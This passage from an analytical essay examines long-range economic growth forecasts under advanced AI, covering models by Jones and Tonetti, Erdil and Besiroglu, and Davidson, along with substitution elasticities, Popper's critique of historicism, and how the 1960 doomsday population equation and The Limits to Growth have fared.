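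Economists responded by trying to build models from quantities that a change of policy should not affect, such as people's tastes and the technology available to firms. They often call these quantities structural parameters. Such a model can remain valid under a new inflation target if it describes expectations correctly. It is less reliable when technology itself changes, because technology is one of the things the modeller assumed would stay the same.

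### Parameters that AI might change

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, raises this problem for a model by the growth economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, in which bottlenecks in production hold back the gains from automation. The model implies that output will be about 4% higher by 2040. Jones and Tonetti set its parameters using more than 40 years of data. Coey finds that very reasonable for measuring how much automation contributed to past growth, but doubts that those parameters will stay the same as AI improves.

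His main example is the equation for the production of ideas:

new ideas per year = q·R^λ·Q^φ

Here Q is the existing stock of ideas, R is research spending, and q is a constant. The exponent φ measures how much old ideas help researchers find new ones, and λ measures how strongly extra research spending raises the output of ideas. Coey suggests AI could raise φ by making earlier work easier to find and recombine, and λ by helping scientists choose better directions.

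Small changes in these exponents can matter a great deal. Dividing both sides by Q gives the growth rate of ideas, q·R^λ·Q^(φ−1). If research spending grows at a constant rate r, and φ is below 1, the growth rate of ideas settles where the two powers balance, at

λ·r/(1 − φ)

If r = 4%, λ = 0.5 and φ = 0 (all invented values), ideas grow by 2% a year. Raising φ to 0.5 doubles this rate to 4%, and raising λ to 0.75 as well brings it to 6%. In Jones and Tonetti's model, faster growth would also fund more research, a feedback that this calculation leaves out.

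Coey has little evidence that the exponents are changing, though he writes that it is still early and that anecdotes are accumulating. He also concedes that suggesting extensions to a model is far easier than building them. The parameters could also move the other way if, for instance, AI drew scientists towards problems that are easy for machines but matter little. The Lucas critique is a reason to distrust the old values, but it provides no way to tell whether the new ones will be higher or lower.

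### Institutions that the equations take for granted

Growth models also depend on existing institutions that don't appear in their equations. They normally assume that owners of capital keep it and receive its income. In practice, ownership is often a database entry that matters because a state is willing and able to enforce it. Advanced AI could change who has the power to enforce such claims. AI systems might also come to own property and have goals of their own, in which case a model of human saving and spending would leave out some owners.

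Even the distinction between capital and labour might not apply. A tractor is capital, because people build it, own it and decide what it does. A machine that learns new tasks, makes its own decisions and can be copied in minutes is capital in some respects and labour in others. Its owners could also expand the workforce by copying it, whereas the number of human workers changes slowly.

A conditional projection can avoid much of this difficulty by listing secure property rights among its conditions, but a forecast also has to allow for the chance that those conditions don't hold. As an invented example, suppose a forecast depends on ten assumptions, each with an independent 90% chance of still holding after advanced AI arrives. The chance that all ten hold is only about 35%. The forecast might still be roughly right in some of the other cases, because some assumptions can fail without changing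 the answer. But a modeller who leaves institutions out of the equations can't use those equations to find out which assumptions matter.

Fitted curves are less exposed to this objection than structural models. Roodman's output series covers ancient empires, slave economies and communist states. If growth followed one curve through all of them, the curve can't depend heavily on any one set of property rights. However, people did the inventing in all of these societies.

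### One pattern for all of history

A forecaster can also avoid choosing between reference classes by putting everything in the same one. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes an early attempt by the historian Henry Adams. In 1904 he used the doubling of coal extraction to derive a "Law of Acceleration", which he later extended to human thought. He expected progress to look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

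Kurzweil's more recent law covers the history of the universe from the first chemical structures to a singularity he predicts for the mid-2040s. He accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, with rapid growth followed by a plateau. But he claims that new technologies keep replacing old ones, each with a steeper curve, so overall progress stays exponential. This makes the law hard to test, because whenever progress slows, a supporter can say that the next S-curve is about to begin.

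Theodore Modis, a longstanding critic of Kurzweil, thinks that technological progress as a whole follows an S-curve, as individual technologies do, and that Kurzweil mistakes the middle of that curve for endless exponential growth. Kurzweil has replied that they disagree only about when the curves will level off. Modis has himself misjudged where a curve would level off. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at around 72% of the population, though he called the forecast notional. The figure for the United States is now about 92% and still rising. Internet use is a favourable case for an S-curve because a percentage has a known maximum, while the maximum for technological progress as a whole is unknown.

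Fisher and Severini conclude that people who expect AI to transform society must give good reasons for believing that the historical process stays much the same over the long term. It is fair to ask this of Kurzweil, or of anyone else who extends a single curve across history. Yudkowsky, however, expects a transformation because he thinks the process will change, so he has a different claim to defend. The demand also applies to people who expect growth to stay near 2 or 3% until 2100.

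### Popper's argument from the growth of knowledge

Fisher and Severini report that the systems theorist Graeme Donald Snooks has charged Kurzweil with "unscientific historicism". The philosopher Karl Popper made that charge famous in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), where he attacked the belief that history follows laws that let us predict its course. In the preface, he gives a short argument that can be put as follows:

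1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no science of history that predicts as physics does, and historicism fails.

Most growth economists explain long-run growth by new ideas, so they can readily accept the premise that knowledge influences history. The decisive claim is that future knowledge can't be predicted, which Popper defends on logical grounds. If someone could work out today what scientists will discover only tomorrow, it would already be known today.

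This argument works well against forecasts of what people will discover, since nobody in 1900 could have fully described a transistor without inventing it. But it doesn't rule out forecasts of how fast knowledge will grow. A librarian can predict roughly how many physics papers will appear next year without knowing what will be in them. Moore's law held for decades, although nobody in 1970 could have designed the chips of 2000.

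People can also predict what a future invention will do without knowing how it will work. They expected flying machines long before anyone could build one, partly because they had seen birds. Human brains are similar evidence that general intelligence is physically possible. But we cannot use brains to predict when machines will match them, just as people could not use birds to predict when powered flight would arrive.

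Popper also argued against forecasts of rates. He wrote that a trend is not a law, because it lasts only as long as the conditions that sustain it. Even a trend that has lasted thousands of years may change within a decade, and population growth was one of his examples. The world population growth rate peaked in the 1960s, soon after the book appeared, and then began a long decline.

The rate of discovery is also harder to separate from its content when an invention changes how people invent. The number of physics papers is predictable partly because physicists keep working in much the same way. Machines that did research could change the rate of discovery, and the size of the change would depend on what they could do, what they cost and where they failed. We can't know these things in the detail a precise forecast would need, because the machines don't exist yet. Popper's logic therefore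 counts against precise forecasts of growth after such an invention, though not against every forecast of growth in 2080.

Popper exempted some social science predictions from his argument, allowing that economists can test a theory by predicting what will happen under certain conditions. A claim about how growth would respond if machines could do all human work is a prediction of this kind. However, economists can't test it in the usual way until machines can do all that work, so for now they have to judge it by the evidence for its assumptions.

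## What economic theory adds where data run out

Economists have to rely on assumptions about production and research to derive how an economy would grow if machines did all the work. Some of these assumptions have far more support than others, so the critics' fourth premise, that mathematics adds no evidence, matters most for the poorly supported ones.

### When output can buy workers

The feedback that Davidson thinks AI could restart depends on inputs he calls accumulable, meaning that more output leads to more of them. Machines are already accumulable, and labour would be too if a company sold a robot that could do any job more cheaply than a person.

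Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, reduce this story to a condition on two numbers. They write output as

Y = A·K^β

where K covers everything that output can buy, AI workers included, and A is the level of technology. The exponent β is the percentage by which output rises when K rises by 1%. For the other number they use an estimate by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues from American data, that technology grows by about 0.32% for every 1% growth in research effort. If K and research spending both grow at the rate g, output must grow at

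(β + 0.32)·g

With β = 1, this comes to 1.32g. Output grows faster than its inputs, and the extra output adds to those inputs, so growth keeps accelerating. If people still do all the labour and β is a third, the sum is 0.65g, and growth fades unless an outside source, such as a rising population, sustains it. The threshold between the two cases is β = 0.68.

Some support for these assumptions comes from outside the output series. The case for β = 1 is that copying every factory along with its staff should double output, which is hard to dispute as long as land and energy are not in short supply. For the link between people and ideas, Davidson cites Michael Kremer's comparison of five regions that had no contact with one another. Their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE, which had a 1 in 120 probability of happening by chance. Davidson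 adds that Eurasia may simply have started with better plants and animals to domesticate.

Erdil and Besiroglu also describe a route to explosive growth that needs no new technology, only cheap AI workers. Ignoring depreciation, their formula is

growth rate ≈ 1,262·s/c^0.7

where s is the share of output that the economy invests and c is the cost in dollars of a system that does one person's work. They put c at about $15,000, using hardware prices of the time and a best guess that the brain performs 10^15 operations a second. Investing 20% of output then gives growth of about 30%. But if the brain performs 10^16 operations a second, which they treat as a high-end estimate, c is $150,000 and growth is only about 6%. This particular uncertainty matters less over long periods. Erdil and Besiroglu expect hardware costs to halve roughly every two and a half years, which would make up a tenfold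 difference in a little over eight.

### How confident the authors are

In the main text of his report, Davidson puts the probability of explosive growth this century above 10%, based on a chance of more than 30% that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time and a chance of more than a third that explosive growth follows. All three figures are lower bounds. In an appendix, he gives his actual estimates of about 45% for AI that can do any job a person can do remotely (a "virtual worker") by 2080, and about 60% for explosive growth if AI has that kind of impact. Multiplying these and adding a little for other causes gives about 30%, though he warns that on another day he might say 15% or 60%.

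Erdil and Besiroglu report the 30% estimate as conditional on advanced AI, but the original estimate already includes the chance that such AI never arrives. The original's conditional estimate is twice as high. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that if AI can do nearly all economic tasks, explosive growth this century is "about as likely as not", which they define as 33% to 66%. They call anything below 20% unreasonably low. In their introduction, however, they make the stronger claim that the odds of widespread automation and explosive growth both happening are about even.

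They reach this estimate after reviewing nine objections. On their scale, five have a 10% to 33% chance of blocking explosive growth, and four have a 1% to 10% chance. If we take 20% and 5% as typical values and treat the objections as independent, the chance that none of them succeeds is about 27%, which is below the range they settle on. They argue that the objections are not independent, because if large numbers of AI workers can get round one obstacle, they can probably get round others. This is sensible, but nobody has data on how strong the correlation is.

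To answer the objection that some scarce input other than labour will hold growth back, they use history. Growth has sped up about thirtyfold since the farming era, and one bottleneck, population, appeared along the way. Applied to this record, a standard rule for estimating rates from few events gives a 40% chance of another bottleneck before growth speeds up tenfold more. They then lower the figure because they can't find a resource that would run out soon enough. So a theoretical argument meant to make up for sparse data depends, at this point, on a single observation.

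Davidson's theory also leads him to expect economic growth to slow without advanced AI. He sees about a 75% chance that steady growth in living standards ultimately came from a growing population, which supplied ever more researchers as ideas became harder to find, and the United Nations expects population growth to slow. He estimates about a 40% chance that economic growth slows this century and a 25% chance that it stays near its recent rate.

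### One number and very different economies

So far, machines have replaced people completely. If they replace people only in some work, the outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can stand in for another. With two equally important inputs, K and L, economists usually write

Y = (½·K^ρ + ½·L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Suppose K and L both start at 1, so that output is also 1, and then K rises to 100 while L stays at 1. If σ = 0.5, then ρ = −1. The bracket becomes ½ × 0.01 + ½ = 0.505, and output is 1/0.505, or about 2. If σ = 2, then ρ = ½. The bracket is ½ × 10 + ½ = 5.5, and output is 5.5², or about 30. At σ = 1 the formula is undefined because ρ is zero, but as σ approaches 1, output approaches √(K·L), which is 10.

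| Elasticity σ | Output, K up 100-fold | Output, K up a million-fold | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.87 | 6.8 | 46 | 103 |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | none |
| 2 | 30 | about 250,000 | none |

If the elasticity of substitution is below 1, output has a ceiling however large K becomes, because the scarce input limits it. Above 1, an economy can grow without limit by accumulating the abundant input. Erdil and Besiroglu take a range of 0.45 to 0.87 from a survey of American estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour. Within that range, the ceiling varies from less than twice to about a hundred times starting output.

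The example is too pessimistic in one way, because people whose jobs disappear can move to the work that machines can't do. Erdil and Besiroglu allow for this. If machines supply unlimited amounts of every task except a fraction f, and all the workers crowd into what is left, output rises by a factor of

f^(−1/(1−σ))

With a tenth of tasks left to people and σ = 0.5, the gain is 100-fold. With a quarter left and σ at one third, it is only 8-fold. With a tenth left and σ = 0.87, the formula gives a gain of about 49 million-fold, which mainly shows that unlimited machine output is a bad assumption when inputs are so easy to swap. Erdil and Besiroglu make this point themselves, noting that output can't rise more than tenfold if AI adds only nine times the existing input to each task.

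These are one-time gains, so their effect on growth depends on how long they take. A 100-fold gain averages 30% a year if it takes 17.5 years, but less than 6% if it takes 80. The production function does not indicate which is more likely.

If machines can do every task, the elasticity of substitution (σ) hardly matters, because no input stays scarce. The claim that full automation would speed up growth therefore holds for a wide range of σ values, but claims about 90% automation depend on which value is used.

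### Knife edges

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) objects that results like Erdil and Besiroglu's follow trivially from a delicate assumption. In such models, once machines replace workers, output depends only on inputs that output can buy. Diminishing returns then slow growth toward zero if the exponent on those inputs is slightly below 1, while output accelerates toward infinity if it is slightly above 1. Nobody can measure the exponent precisely enough to tell which case applies.

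This is right about the very long run, but it matters less for a forecast to 2100. If an economy's stock of machines is growing at 30% a year, with technology fixed, the reciprocal of that growth rate changes each year by 1 minus the exponent, by the same algebra as for the scale effect. After fifty years the machines are growing at 23% a year with an exponent of 0.98, 30% with an exponent of 1, and 43% with 1.02. In the last case, the singularity comes 167 years after the start. A forecaster looking at this century doesn't need to know whether the exponent is slightly above or below 1. An exponent of 0.7 would change the forecast, since growth falls to about 16% within ten years.

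The objection is stronger against the research exponent. Erdil and Besiroglu's argument works with a β as low as 0.68 only because new ideas supply the other 0.32. The Foundation for American Innovation expects that 0.32 to drift towards zero without a major technological breakthrough. Bloom and colleagues found that American research productivity halves about every 13 years, so research effort has to double that often to sustain steady growth. The 0.32 already allows for this decline. But it reflects familiar increases in effort by human researchers, and nobody has seen what happens when effort rises a thousandfold in a decade.

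Davidson points out that most endogenous growth models produce constant exponential growth only if some parameter takes one exact value, a "knife-edge" condition, and he cites a proof that covers a wide class of such models. His preferred explanation of steady growth requires population to grow at a constant rate, which it won't. If knife-edge conditions are a reason to distrust a forecast, they are also a reason to distrust a forecast of 2% growth until 2100.

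A market mechanism could push the economy back towards steady growth. The Foundation for American Innovation illustrates one with a pizzeria. The more pizza it makes, the more it can invest in making pizza better, but eventually customers want hamburgers, and ideas about pizza don't help much with those. New products spread research thinly, so increasing returns in each firm need not add up to increasing returns for the whole economy. Davidson discusses a similar 2020 model by Pietro Peretto, in which new firms dilute research by exactly the amount needed for steady growth. He finds it implausible that, as the model implies, the number of firms should grow faster than the population, since many markets have become more concentrated, and that banning new firms would send output to infinity. Studying the model still led him to raise his estimate for steady growth slightly. That seems about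 right, because such a mechanism could exist even if Peretto's version is wrong.

### Weak links

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) model in detail how a few tasks that are hard to automate could restrain growth. Their model economy combines many tasks, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) below 1. Either people or machines can do each task, and firms switch a task to machines once machines become cheaper. If every task but one had infinite output, total output would equal the output of that remaining task, which Jones and Tonetti call a weak link.

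Suppose software makes up 2% of the economy. With σ = 0.5, infinite software would raise output by a factor of 1/0.98, or about 2%. Computing offers a rough check on this. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes Jones's estimate that a desktop machine now has 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s, and asks whether anyone who knew this in advance would have predicted that American growth would stay at about 2%. If computing had started with a 2% weight and a σ of 2, that increase would have multiplied output about 40,000 times. Output grew far less than that, which rules out easy substitution between computing and everything else, at least for the computers of the last fifty years. Those computers couldn't do most human work, and advanced AI is supposed to change that.

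Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each performs. On this account, automation helps mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving workers to quickly improving machines. If American businesses had stopped automating further tasks in 1950, 87% of the productivity growth between then and 2023 would not have happened.

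They then let automation produce ideas as well as goods and simulate the future twice. In one simulation, AI continues the pattern of the whole private business sector, and growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. In the other, the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, and income becomes infinite around 2060. The two simulations use the same equations but assume that AI will resemble different parts of the past, so the structural model does not avoid the reference class problem.

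These measurements are fragile. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks firms automated and when, a measurement they call "heroic". They also assume that the tasks firms automate at any moment are ones where labour is more expensive than average. Both choices are reasonable, and other researchers can check them, but the results have already changed. In the February abstract, which Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026) reproduces, the gap between machines and people was at least 5 points a year, though on a slightly different definition. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk from the same month, attributes around half of past economic growth to automation. That need not conflict with the 87%, because economic growth also includes the effect of having more workers and machines.

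Critics of Jones and Tonetti's model mostly accept weak links but dispute how long they will last. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) reports that growth reaches 13% by 2040 in the model's fastest scenario. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30%, and thinks automation will come sooner than Jones and Tonetti consider. Coey notes that new ideas in the model improve all tasks in the same general way, whereas companies would have strong reason to aim research at the bottlenecks. He also suggests adding a stock of digital workers that grows with investment, which could directly relieve the shortage of human labour. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth will speed up only after the vast majority of weak links are gone. They disagree about how quickly machines will take over the hardest tasks, which is a forecast about technology,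 but none of them disputes the algebra.

### Whether data can settle the parameters

A parameter is identified if data could, at least in principle, reveal its value. The elasticity of substitution often fails this test. In the simplest model with two inputs, the income of capital relative to that of labour is

(B·K/(A·L))^((σ−1)/σ)

where B measures how productive machines are and A how productive workers are. Suppose machines per worker double over some period and the two shares of income stay the same. Perhaps σ is 1, in which case the shares never change. Or perhaps workers became twice as productive relative to machines, so that A/B doubled too. The bracket is then unchanged, and the shares stay constant whether σ is 0.5 or 2. National accounts contain K, L and the income shares, but no column for A or B. Another century of the same statistics would leave the problem where it was.

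To get an estimate, economists have to assume something more, such as that A and B grow at constant rates, and the estimate depends on that assumption. They can't tell A and B apart just by looking at technology, because it's often unclear what counts as which. For example, Jones and Tonetti ask whether a better computer is like owning two old ones or like having more hours in the day.

They also point out that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour differs from the elasticity between tasks, because firms can respond to a shortage of workers by automating more tasks. The long-run elasticity between capital and labour therefore probably overstates how easily one task can replace another. Erdil and Besiroglu use estimates of the capital-labour elasticity in a formula that requires the elasticity between tasks. If tasks are harder to substitute than their range of 0.45 to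 0.87 implies, partial automation will bring smaller gains than they calculate.

Evidence on research returns is also mixed. In their main argument, Erdil and Besiroglu assume that technology grows by 0.32% for every 1% growth in the number of researchers. In an appendix about the limits of past growth, they use exponents from two reviews of earlier studies, which imply growth of 1% instead. Putting 1 in place of 0.32 in their condition would lower the required β from 0.68 to zero.

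Researchers have tried to measure how well AI companies can substitute research labor for computing power. Some people expect AI systems to improve AI software faster and faster without any new hardware. This could happen if clever researchers, human or artificial, can make up for a shortage of computing power. But if every idea needs a large experiment to test it, a fixed stock of chips will limit their progress.

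Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, fitted the formula given earlier to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with research computing power and research labour as the two inputs. They estimated that the inputs are substitutes (σ above 1) in their basic version, but complements (σ below 1) in a version that accounts for the size of the most advanced models. This adjustment can matter so much because the computing power needed to train the largest models can grow as fast as a lab's total supply. If both rise 100-fold, for example, the lab has far more computing power per researcher but can run no more full-scale experiments than before.

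The sample is necessarily tiny. Four companies observed once a year for eleven years would give at most 44 observations, and there are fewer because Anthropic dates only from 2021 and DeepSeek from 2023. The companies also bought more chips and hired more people at the same time, so it is hard to tell what would happen if only one of these inputs increased. The data do not settle whether software alone can produce an explosion, since two defensible versions of one formula put σ on opposite sides of the threshold for it.

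### Feedback in AI research

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) divides the feedback into two effects. Better algorithms directly affect the search for further improvements, perhaps making it harder because the easy ones have already been found. They also make AI systems more capable, so those systems do more research. Each effect has an elasticity, the percentage change in the pace of improvement when algorithms get 1% better. If the two elasticities add up to more than 1, progress accelerates.

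With invented values of 0.4 for the direct effect and 0.8 for the effect through more capable AI, the total is 1.2, and the growth rate of algorithmic quality rises by about 15% each time that quality doubles. If a bottleneck halves the second effect to 0.4, the total is 0.8, and the growth rate falls by about 13% with each doubling. The paper lists several things that could weaken the effect, including shortages of human labour for research tasks that AI can't do, and of computing power for experiments, training or running the AI researchers. An estimate of the feedback from a period when none of these was scarce would be too high for a period when one is.

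To reach a definite result, later work takes on a narrower problem. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models only the conditions under which AI can replace human thinking in research. It treats research as a set of complementary tasks and distinguishes progress that lets AI do more research with the same computing power from progress that shrinks the share of tasks only people can do. Its author acknowledges that the model leaves out bottlenecks in computing power for training and experiments. So even if the model implies an intelligence explosion, the bottleneck implied by Whitfill and Wu's second estimate could still prevent one.

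### Where the spread in forecasts comes from

Published forecasts of what AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1% to 30%, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). The article attributes this range to disagreement over whether AI will master hard tasks, whether institutions will let it spread, and whether it can automate innovation.

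Economists' projections for AI range from Daron Acemoglu's estimate that it will raise American productivity by 0.71% over ten years to Anton Korinek's scenarios, in which growth reaches 18% a year. AI Frontiers calls this a 25-fold difference, but that compares a ten-year total with an annual rate. Acemoglu's estimate comes to about 0.07% a year, so the ratio is closer to 250.

Acemoglu thinks AI will affect about 5% of output, so his estimated gain of 0.71% implies savings of roughly 14% on the affected work. If AI cut costs by the same 14% across half the economy, the gain would be about 7% in a decade. If it halved costs across half the economy, output would rise by about a third, which is still under 3% a year. Disagreement about which tasks AI can do therefore accounts for the lower part of the range, but not for growth of 30% a year. A forecast that high requires feedback, with AI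 producing either more workers or more ideas.

Even forecasters who leave feedback out can differ widely. Jones and Tonetti report that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's empirical choices and estimated 0.7 percentage points of extra growth a year, about ten times his figure. The disagreement over how much institutions will slow adoption looks smaller. AI Frontiers contrasts Goldman Sachs's forecast of 1.5% a year, which treats AI as a technology like electricity, with forecasts of barely 0.5% from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which expects licensing, liability and regulation to slow adoption.

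AI Frontiers recommends tracking data on each assumption separately. If AI is mastering hard tasks, wage gaps between occupations should narrow faster than retraining can explain. If institutions are becoming less of a barrier to AI, adoption should pick up in regulated fields such as health care. If AI is automating innovation, research output should begin to rise with spending on computing power rather than with the number of scientists. Each of these signs could appear long before world growth changed. But wage gaps can also narrow for reasons unrelated to AI, so the evidence will usually be harder to interpret than these examples suggest.

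### What a derivation can establish

Defenders of growth theory can accept that mathematics creates no evidence and still claim that a model shows what follows from its assumptions. Anyone who accepts that machines can do every job cheaply, that doubling the economy's inputs roughly doubles its output, and that no other resource runs short also has to accept much faster growth. A critic who rejects that conclusion has to say which assumption they reject, which is more useful than arguing about whether 30% growth sounds absurd.

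The derivation also shows that knowing what an AI worker will cost, or how easily one task can replace another, would narrow the forecasts for this century far more than a slightly better estimate of the returns to machines.

A model can also show that beliefs that seem plausible separately cannot all be true. Suppose a forecaster holds that technology grows by 1% for every 1% growth in research effort, that research effort rises in step with output, and that capital has its usual exponent of a third. Each belief has some support in this literature. But if output and capital grow at the rate g, technology and capital together contribute 1.33g to output growth, before counting any new workers. Growth would already be accelerating without advanced AI, yet income per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate for 150 years. At least one of the three beliefs must therefore be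 wrong. It is most likely the second, because research has so far depended on people, and their numbers have not kept pace with output.

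## How long-range growth forecasts have fared

Forecasts can also be judged by their results, but few long-range growth forecasts are old enough. One exception is the article that began this literature, published in *Science* in November 1960. In it, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a superexponential curve to world population and found that it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. That date has now passed, and world population was about 8.3 billion a month before it, according to Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026).

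### The doomsday equation

The three researchers collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, leaving out any that seemed to copy another. Their equation, which Roodman later adapted, was g = s·y^B with population in place of output. Its solution is

N = K/(t0 − t)^k

where N is population, t is the date, t0 is the date of the singularity and k is 1/B. The best fit had K = 1.79 × 10^11, k = 0.99 and t0 = 2026.87. Since k is almost exactly 1, population doubles whenever the time left until t0 halves.

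The typical error was about 7%. By the paper's calculations, Charlemagne could have used the formula and the evidence of his own time to date doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The paper put its own error at about ten years, because it extrapolated only 4% beyond the last observation.

That percentage counts calendar years, which makes the extrapolation look much smaller than it was. On the fitted curve, population doubled about five times between the time of Christ and 1958, and would then have to double infinitely many times in the remaining 69 years.

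The forecast was partly a joke. The margin of error on t0 was 5.5 years either way, so the data could not determine an exact day, and 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, as Yakovenko (2025) points out in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*. The original article also warns that our great-great-grandchildren will not starve but "will be squeezed to death". Its subtitle says that population will approach infinity if it grows as it has for two millennia. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* reported further conditions, including no nuclear war and an unlimited food supply.

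They were serious about the curve, however. When mathematicians and demographers wrote to *Science* calling the work "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", the authors defended both the mathematics and the conclusions, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026). By the 1980s, textbooks on genetics, ecology and demography were citing the equation, usually uncritically.

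### Thirty good years

The table compares the equation with United Nations estimates for the middle of each year. Growth rates are annual averages over the following ten years.

| Year | Equation (billions) | Actual (billions) | Error | Growth, equation | Growth, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | −7% | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | −11% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | −10% | 2.4% | 1.8% |
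| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 | −4% | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 | +14% | 4.7% | 1.3% |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 | +60% | 9.3% | 1.2% |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 | +263% | | |

For three decades, the equation's main error was underestimating the world's population. Umpleby's list, *Papers on World Population*, includes a 1987 follow-up in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". During the 1970s and 1980s, the equation did better than many demographers' projections, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026).

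Accounts differ on when world population diverged from the doomsday forecast. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) dates the divergence to a few years after 1960, *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) to the late 1970s, and SciTechDaily to around 1993. According to the abstract of Willms's talk, *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, population was still ahead of schedule in 1994, halfway to the predicted doomsday.

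Much of the disagreement disappears once population levels are separated from growth rates. The equation's total passed the actual total between mid-1993 and mid-1994, but actual growth had stopped accelerating in the 1960s and was slower than the equation's by the 1980s. The actual population was larger than the equation's at that point, so the equation's total took more than a decade to catch up. Comparing only the totals in 1990 would have shown a reassuringly small error of 4%, even though the law of growth behind the forecast no longer held.

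A forecast of constant percentage growth would have done at least as well over those thirty years. Growth of 1.9% a year, the rate now estimated for the 1950s, would have taken the actual 1960 population of 3.0 billion to 5.3 billion in 1990, which is almost exactly right, and to 9.3 billion in 2020, which is 18% too high. The equation's success up to 1990 was therefore no evidence that growth would keep accelerating.

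Supporters could also defend the idea by moving the date. *Hominid evolution* (2010) reports that no significant deviation from von Foerster's formula was yet clearly observable, although the original equation by then overestimated world population by about 60%. The paper uses a later singularity date, which it says fits both recent years and the distant past better.

### What the equation left out

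The equation makes the growth rate depend only on the number of people. It has no separate terms for births and deaths, so it cannot represent parents deciding to have fewer children. The population growth rate peaked in the early 1960s, when the article was new. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Popular Science that the article's picture of growth was right, but stopped being right just as it appeared.

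Von Foerster and his colleagues had considered lower fertility only as a policy. They proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would cut the birth rate to about half its 1960 level, or slightly more than two children per family. The world birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level. Their defenders can reasonably reply that the condition in the subtitle was not met and that the article had named the change that would avert the singularity. But von Foerster and his colleagues had seen no sign that this change was coming, and their article describes the gap between births and deaths as still widening "every minute".

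Adding fertility to the equation would not have solved the problem by itself, because forecasters would then have had to predict fertility. The demographer Peter McDonald considers that difficult more than about ten years ahead, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026).

Yakovenko has proposed a new curve. He finds that population followed a hyperbola only from about 1700 to 2000, with a singularity in 2030, and then fell below it. To describe the slowdown he adds one more number, τ, which he estimates at 32 years:

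N = C/√((2030 − t)² + τ²)

Far from 2030, τ has little effect and the curve nearly matches von Foerster's. Near 2030, τ keeps the denominator above zero, so population peaks at 8.23 billion instead of becoming infinite. Because the formula is symmetrical, population then falls to 5.8 billion by 2062. In its 2024 projections, the United Nations expected a peak of about 10.3 billion in the 2080s.

Yakovenko's new forecast already looks too low. His curve peaks in 2030, but Popular Science's figure of 8.3 billion for October 2026 is above that peak, though he warns that he fitted the curve to World Bank figures, which run slightly below the UN's. He chose the extra term after seeing the slowdown, so its good fit to the years after 2000 is weak evidence about the decades after 2030.

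### World Dynamics and The Limits to Growth

The best-known long-range forecasts of the 1970s pointed towards collapse. In *World Dynamics* (1971), the engineer Jay Forrester built a computer model in which population, capital, farming, natural resources and pollution affect one another. Donella Meadows and colleagues developed a larger version for *The Limits to Growth* (1972), a report to the Club of Rome, an international group of scientists, officials and business people.

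In the standard run of *The Limits to Growth*, industry grows until resources become scarce. Obtaining them takes more and more capital, which leaves less to replace worn-out factories. Industrial output falls, food and health care decline with it, and population eventually falls too, all before 2100.

The arithmetic of depletion explains much of this result. The models start with enough resources for 250 years at the rate of use in 1970. If use grows at a rate r, a supply of R years lasts only

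ln(1 + r·R)/r

years. The growth rates in the next table are invented, but they show how the assumptions affect the date.

| Annual change in resource use | Supply at the 1970 rate | Supply lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 250 years | 250 years |
| +4% | 250 years | 60 years |
| +4% | 500 years | 76 years |
| +2% | 250 years | 90 years |
| −0.5% | 250 years | forever |

Doubling the supply delays exhaustion by only 16 years, which is the report's central warning about exponential growth. (When Meadows and colleagues doubled the resources in their own model, the simulated world collapsed from pollution instead.) But the outcome changes completely if technology lets the economy use a little less each year, and arithmetic alone can't determine whether it will.

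Nordhaus focused on such assumptions in his 1973 critique of Forrester. He counted 43 variables and 22 non-linear relationships in Forrester's model and objected that none of them came from data or empirical studies. He also thought the model had the effect of income on population backwards, since birth rates tend to fall as countries get richer. When he allowed for technical progress and substitutes for scarce resources, the model's economy no longer had to collapse.

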